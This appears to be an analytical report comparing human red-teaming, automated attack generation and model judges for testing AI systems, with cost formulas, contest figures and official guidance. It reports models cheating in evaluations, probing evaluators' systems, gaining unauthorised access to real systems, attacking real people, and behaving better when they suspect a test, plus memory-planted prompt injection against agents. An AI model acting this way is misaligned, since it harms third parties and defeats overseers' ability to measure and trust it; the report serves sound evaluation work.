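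The groups of attack strategies from Anthropic's comparison of people with its automated system, Anvil, can serve as an illustration. People used 48 kinds of attack, Anvil used 36, and 30 were common to both. Anvil therefore found 30 of the 48 human kinds, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all the kinds that exist, then its 36 are 62.5% of the total:

total ≈ 48 × 36 ÷ 30 ≈ 58

People and Anvil together used 54 kinds, so about four would remain unseen. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because the calculation assumes that Anvil is no more likely to find a strategy that people found than one they missed. But some strategies are obvious to everyone, and Anvil runs on a model that learned from human writing, so it probably shares many human habits.

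Suppose, for example, that there are 100 kinds of attack, half obvious and half obscure, and each side finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each side then finds 45 kinds, with an average of 32.5 in common. The formula gives 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, or about 62, instead of 100. That is barely more than the 57 or 58 kinds the two sides found between them, so the estimate would misleadingly make the search look almost complete.

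Two groups of testers with different specialities would find few of the same attacks, so the estimate of what they missed would be too high. The estimate also depends on how finely the attacks are divided into types, and it applies only to the system and subject that both groups tested.

### What each approach tends to miss

The table draws together the typical gaps in human red-teaming, automated test generation and judging by models.

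| Kind of failure | Human testers | Automated test generation | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In less common languages** | Few tests per language, and only if the organisers recruit speakers | Limited by the generator's own command of the language | Less consistent in some languages |
| **Slow harms over many turns** | Can find them, but each conversation takes time | Often sends single messages; auditors hold longer but still limited conversations | Miss early failures if they read only the last reply |
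| **In specialist fields** | Experts find them, crowdworkers often don't | Generators may lack the knowledge or refuse to write the test | Less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity |
| **Agent actions** | Can examine a whole product, but cannot follow every action | Simulated tools may leave out what a real system allows | May rely on the agent's account of what it did |
| **Harms nobody defined** | Most likely to notice them | Follows its starting material and its reward | Follows its rubric |

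All three methods miss harms that develop over weeks, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. A human tester can play a lonely user for an afternoon, and an automated auditor can do so for 30 turns, but neither can show what months of daily use would do to a real person.

Agents with a memory create a similar problem, since an attack can start in one session and cause harm in another. *AutoRedClaw* points out that many benchmarks begin with a malicious instruction already in the agent's files, so they don't test whether an attacker could have put it there. The paper measures separately how often an instruction can be planted and how often a planted instruction causes harm. If, for example, 40% of attempts to plant an instruction succeed and 50% of planted instructions cause harm, the whole attack works about 20% of the time, provided the two stages are independent. A benchmark that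 covered only the second stage would report a 50% success rate.

Most of the agent systems tested had an attack success rate (ASR) above 50%, higher than on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks. The researchers had checked the generated cases in trial runs on OpenClaw, and this step may have favoured effective attacks. Even so, an agent that does well on an older benchmark may not have faced attacks on its memory.

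Agents can also do things that no test was meant to detect. In one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. AISI says no damage resulted. The institute also used a model to count cases of cheating in its tests, and it treats the totals as lower limits because that model may have missed some.

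Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and the agents found three of the incidents. They missed the fourth because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access.

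Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search failed because of what it left out, so a more accurate judge would not have helped.

### When the model suspects a test

All three approaches assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, undermines that assumption whether a person or a program wrote the test. Even if a judge model grades every answer correctly, its results can still mislead if the tested model would have answered real users differently.

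Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

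The two figures for Mythos 5.2 measure different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered whether it was being tested. For Anthropic's figure, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge counted a transcript only if the suspicion of being tested seemed to influence something the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how large this influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

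Counting only the suspicions that a model states can make evaluation awareness seem to be falling when it is rising. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy institute, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results only if it suspects tests and real conversations at different rates. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't, and that it is suspicious in 96% of tests but only 5% of real conversations. Its measured failure rate is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 1.4%. Its rate in real use is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%. Running more of the same tests would make the 1.4% estimate more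 precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 9.6%.

The evaluators could set aside every test that the model visibly suspected, but only 40 of 1,000 would remain. If the model passed all 40, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would still allow a failure rate of up to 7.5%. The remaining tests might also be unusual in other ways, and the model might have suspected some of them without showing it.

Some evidence suggests that models can tell tests from real use. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity appeared largely to distinguish the two, though the company had by then seen only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

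A small experiment with a later model found a larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task in which they could cheat, with and without a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the other scenarios designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring.

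The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger signal than most tests give. But the design is good because it changes only what the model is told about the test, so the difference between the two rates measures the effect of that information, which a rate of suspicion alone cannot do.

Such experiments could help settle a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after a security incident in July 2026, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If recognition is the explanation, some of the apparent improvement would disappear in real use.

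In the incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The four incidents that Anthropic described support this advice, because the models were told in their instructions that the situation was a simulation, but their access was real.

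### More realistic tests and real traffic

Developers have tried to make tests harder to recognise, with partial success. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that Anthropic filtered its audits for realism as early as 2025. Later changes to Petri, the automated auditor, led Claude models to voice less suspicion that they were being tested. When Dish placed targets inside their normal software, model judges found the audits more realistic, but the targets still remarked on being tested. An audit that seems realistic to a judge may therefore still be recognisable to the model being tested.

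*AutoRedClaw* describes another way to make agent tests more realistic. The framework builds working web pages and files for each task, and the agent uses them through its ordinary browser and file tools instead of special test tools. This tests parts of the system that a simplified environment leaves out. But the paper's main results concern attack success, so they don't show whether the agents became less suspicious.

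Some tests cannot be realistic without involving people. In September 2026, Anthropic classified a test of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to run an influence campaign as inconclusive for two reasons. The people it tried to influence were simulated, and a model playing a voter may be easier or harder to persuade than a real voter. Scores were also already close to the test's maximum.

Studying real use avoids the problem of having to imitate it. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI monitors its models during internal use as well as running fixed tests and automated audits. Anthropic's records showed that real users' attempts to extract hidden reasoning had become less successful, which no simulated test could have established. A random sample of real conversations also meets the main condition of the 3 ÷ *n* rule, at least until people start using the model differently.

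The difficulty is the sample size. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million still takes three million clean conversations, and a person or an automated system has to judge each one. A preliminary scan reduces the work, as in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, but evaluators then have to estimate how many failures it missed. Before a release, only staff and trial users provide real traffic, and their requests may be quite unlike the public's.

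## What does each approach cost, and how is the work divided between them?

Evaluators pay once to set up an evaluation, which includes designing the tests, building the software and deciding what counts as a failure. They then pay to run each test, judge each answer and check the judge's verdicts. A published price often covers only some of this, so a method can look much cheaper than it is.

### The cost of one confirmed failure

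A single formula combines these costs:

cost per confirmed failure = (*F* ÷ *n* + *g* + *j* + *q* × *h*) ÷ (*q* × *r*)

- *F* is the set-up cost, and *n* is the number of tests
- *g* is the cost of generating and running one test, and *j* is the cost of judging one answer
- *h* is the cost of having a person check one flagged answer
- *q* is the share of answers that the judge flags, and *r* is the share of flags that are real failures

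The first bracket is the average cost of a test, including an equal share of the set-up cost and the cost of human checks, which only flagged answers need. The second bracket is the share of tests that end in a confirmed failure.

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Automated evaluation | Human red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up (*F*) | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Number of tests (*n*) | 100,000 | 2,000 |
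| Generating and judging one test (*g* + *j*) | $0.02 | $10 |
| One human check (*h*) | $5 | $5 |
| Share flagged (*q*) | 5% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are real (*r*) | 20% | 90% |
| Total cost | $47,000 | $26,000 |
| Confirmed failures | 1,000 | 180 |
| **Cost per confirmed failure** | **$47** | **$144** |

The formula gives (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 = $47 for the automated evaluation and (2.50 + 10 + 0.50) ÷ 0.09 = $144 for human red-teaming.

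Human checking accounts for $25 of the $47 cost of the automated approach, compared with $20 for set-up and $2 for generating and judging the tests. In human red-teaming, checking accounts for less than $6 of the $144 cost, because nearly every problem flagged is real.

Checking costs *h* ÷ *r* per confirmed failure, however many tests the evaluators run. When one flag in five is real, a person has to read five answers, at $5 each, to confirm one failure. The automated evaluation would therefore cost at least $25 per confirmed failure even if the tests were free. The next table changes one feature of the automated case at a time.

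| Change to the automated evaluation | Cost per confirmed failure |
|---|---|
| No change | $47 |
| A better judge removes three quarters of the false alarms but raises *g* + *j* to $0.05 | $35 |
| Each check needs a specialist and costs $50 | $272 |
| The evaluators run only 2,000 tests | $1,027 |
| The target is safer and has a tenth as many real failures | $425 |

The better judge pays for itself because people read fewer false alarms. If each check costs $50, human red-teaming becomes the cheaper method, since its cost rises only to $194. Human red-teaming is also cheaper for a small evaluation, because the automated method's set-up cost is spread over few tests.

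The last row shows a weakness of using cost per failure as a measure. The evaluation is as good as before, but each failure costs nine times as much to find because the developer has made the model safer. If a long run finds no failures, the cost per failure is undefined, but the run still puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

The formula also leaves out how serious or new a failure is. Suppose the 1,000 automated failures belong to 10 kinds and the 180 human ones to 30. The automated evaluation then costs $4,700 per kind of failure and human red-teaming about $870, which reverses the ranking. A developer who wants to know what to fix may care more about these figures than about the cost per individual failure.

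### What people are paid

The crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study earned between $1.50 and $1.90 per conversation. Contest organisers can pay less per attempt. By Gray Swan's figures, the $171,800 in prizes at the 2025 agent contest came to about 10 cents per attempt and $2.77 per success. In the company's first contest, 631 people shared $40,000 for 10,000 submitted jailbreaks, or $4 per jailbreak (Gray Swan, 2024).

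A contest costs more than its prize money. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan also builds the simulated environments and tests whether an agent could escape from them. The participants bear some of the cost too, because many of them work unpaid.

Bounties shift the cost to testers in the same way. Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work on its prototype classifiers, or about $20 an hour. By comparison, *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a study of automated attacks on a practice computer network, assumes that a junior security tester charges $150 an hour. At that rate, the same hours would have cost about $708,000. Professionals might have needed fewer hours, but Anthropic would have had to pay them even if they found nothing.

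The reward for a single report can be much higher. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to nearly $172,000, about as much as the whole prize pool of the 2025 contest (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). OpenAI pays the maximum for an exceptional, critical security flaw rather than an unsafe answer.

Human red-teaming may become more expensive as developers replace chatbots with agents. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than attacking chatbots, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company's contest in October 2026 offered $300,000, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson still thinks a student without a technical background could become competent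 fairly quickly, and the company now offers training for beginners.

### What automated tests cost

Published set-up costs for automated attacks are low because they usually leave out the researchers' time. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system that learns prompt injection strategies and cost about $20 in model usage fees to train, not counting work covered by a software subscription. Reinforcement learning typically needs many more queries to the target, perhaps 10,000, which can cost over $100 for a model such as GPT-5. An attacker trained this way often works poorly on other models, so an evaluator may have to pay again for each target. Even so, an hour of the junior security tester's time costs more than $100.

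The main expense in running the tests varies between systems. In *AMT-X* (2026), a program held multi-turn conversations with six target models, and each attack cost an average of 6.7 cents. About 69% of this went to running the targets, so a cheaper attacking model would have saved little. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent developed attack strategies over two runs that cost $115.85 in total. Judging accounted for between 54% and 72% of the cost because three models scored every answer.

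Reusing AutoRISE's strategies to test another model costs $1 to $3. An evaluator who tested ten more models at $2 each would pay about $14 per model, including the original $115.85. This saving holds only if the old strategies are still a fair test of the new models.

AutoRedClaw, the system for testing personal assistants, has one of the lowest published prices. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported an average cost of at most $0.10 per successful sample. For that price, a model produces the task, the attack and the simulated environment. After 1,500 samples, the success rate was 20.1% for planting a malicious instruction and 46.1% for triggering one already planted.

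The system automates some of the checks that a person would otherwise do. It rejects a test if the condition for success is incomplete, if the agent would not come across the attack while doing its task, or if the condition is already met at the start. For example, if an attack aims to delete a file that was never there, a program that checks only whether the file is absent would count the attack as a success even if the agent ignored it. The system then runs the remaining tests on an agent and keeps those in which the attack works.

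These checks show that the attack worked on one agent, but not that the scenario is plausible or that the harm matters. The $0.10 covers only generation. If human review added $5 per successful sample, the price would be up to $5.10, about 50 times as much.

False findings can also waste money before anyone checks them. In the study of network attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 made 31 confirmed findings at $3.63 each when software organised its work, but only 18 at $8.26 each when it worked from a direct prompt. Part of the difference arose because the model spent money pursuing false findings. By the study's estimate, a junior tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 to cover the same practice network, compared with $112 for the organised system. But the network was built to be easy to attack, and a human tester would also explain the problems and advise on repairs.

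For judging, the price gap between people and models can be even wider. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares the two on TikTok comments that might contain hate speech. A human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about 0.1 cents. The human labelers earned £9 an hour and spent about 19 seconds on each comment. At $150 an hour, a specialist would cost $5 for two minutes reading an answer and $50 for 20 minutes on an agent's transcript.

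Some evaluations report the cost of an attack as their result. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four models with an automated toolkit and estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives estimates from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for the last two. These figures measure how strong the safeguards are. An evaluator would spend more, because they would also have to build the toolkit. A skilled attacker might spend less, since human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

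### How organisations combine people, programs and models

In a common arrangement, people supply ideas for attacks, programs generate variations of them, models judge the answers and people audit a sample of the verdicts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows how this can work on a large scale. The company collects jailbreaks and prompt injections through public contests. Its researchers write benchmarks, run new models on them and publish the results. By December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

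The contest in November 2026 had 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Having a person check every success at $5 each would cost about $790,000. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes across its 19 contests since September 2024.

A benchmark reuses attacks across many models, which spreads the cost of finding them. In the tracker's test of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse, an attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Running a new contest for every release would cost far more, and the results would be harder to compare.

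However, stored attacks eventually become too weak to test newer models well. The US government's CAISI helped analyse the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A benchmark built from attacks on older, weaker models may therefore make a new model look safer than it is. Organisers can get more reusable attacks for their money by directing participants towards the most robust models. CAISI receives the contest data to improve its own evaluations.

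Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results, because it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release and publishes scores for those companies' models. It hides the models' names from contest participants so that they cannot favour a company, but this does not remove Gray Swan's own interest.

Contest participants help to check the judge by appealing against its rejections. Gray Swan's staff reviewed the appeals in one contest, and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, helped to judge the 2025 agent contest, according to Gray Swan (2025). But participants have no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepts their attacks, so organisers still need to check a sample of accepted attacks.

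Some testing is too sensitive for a public contest. Gray Swan runs private contests for developers and admits only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements, which limits the number of testers. Some of these contests use models without safeguards, so testers can examine what a model would do if its safeguards failed.

Developers divide the work in similar ways. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft supplements its own red team and software with an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts. Anthropic combines bounties and government testers with Anvil, Petri and replays of stored attacks.

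How much human checking is needed depends on what the evaluators want to know. In the invented automated case, people read all 5,000 flagged answers for $25,000. To estimate only the failure rate, they could read a random 400 of those answers for $2,000, which would cut the total bill from $47,000 to $24,000. If 20% of the sample were real failures, the evaluators could estimate that the full 5,000 contained roughly 800 to 1,200. But they would have confirmed only about 80 particular failures, which might not be enough for a developer who wanted to fix them all.

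Smaller audits are common but less informative. For *When Scanners Lie* (2026), a study of automated attack tools, one of the researchers labelled 200 answers to check GPT-5.2's verdicts. The answers covered 25 kinds of attack, an average of eight for each. A sample of 200 is enough to reveal a generally unreliable judge, but eight answers are too few to measure its accuracy on any one kind of attack.

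### What official guidance asks of evaluators

In January 2026, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a draft guide called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It says automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but cannot meet every objective. CAISI also asked for comments on when other methods work better, so it had not settled how to divide the work between benchmarks and other methods.

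The international guide from NAAIMES, published in July 2026, builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, because automation can lead them to measure whatever a machine can easily score. They should compare a model judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, and can use automated evaluation for screening alongside periodic human review. NAAIMES also recommends a small trial run before the full evaluation, so that a software error doesn't waste the whole budget. The guide does not cover red-teaming.

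The European Union's code of practice goes further for the most advanced models. The voluntary code gives developers a way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers can run light automated tests at intervals during development, but they must complete a full assessment before release. That assessment must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and tests of whether the safeguards withstand attack. Developers can choose from methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies.

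Under the code, the people who carry out the full assessment also need expertise in both the technology and the risk, shown for example by a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. They should have enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. One person charging $150 an hour would cost $24,000 for 20 eight-hour days, slightly more than the total set-up cost in the invented automated case. Developers also have to involve qualified outside evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already judged safe.

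Developers must explain to the EU's AI Office how they scored each evaluation, and supply at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. Officials can therefore read some of the answers instead of relying on the developer's summary. Five samples are too few to measure a judge's error rate, but the AI Office can ask for more.

### Which work should people keep?

People should decide what to test and what counts as harm. A model can suggest scenarios cheaply, but automating these decisions would save little time because they take up a small part of the total. A mistake at this stage also affects every later test.

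The case for reducing the human role is stronger in producing tests. Automated attacks are cheap, while skilled testers are scarce and the work can distress them. Anvil outperformed human testers in most of Anthropic's comparisons, but it missed 18 kinds of attack that the testers found, and a developer cannot know in advance which of those will matter.

The average contest participant is probably easier to replace with a program than the best one. Nasr and colleagues point out that most attacks in an open contest may come from people who are inexperienced or who repeatedly submit the same thing. Organisers could therefore reward new kinds of attack instead of the number of successes, and use programs to produce the variations.

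People cannot judge every answer in a large evaluation. Even at 19 seconds each, the responses to the 5.7 million messages in the November contest would take about 30,000 hours to read, or a year's work for 15 people. Models therefore have to judge most answers, which leaves people free to judge disputed answers and those in specialist fields.

The final audit is the hardest part to hand over to models, because a second model may share the first one's mistakes. It is also cheap compared with the rest of the evaluation, costing $2,000 of the $24,000 in the invented case. Without it, the evaluators would not know whether the 5,000 flags contained 1,000 real failures or only a handful.
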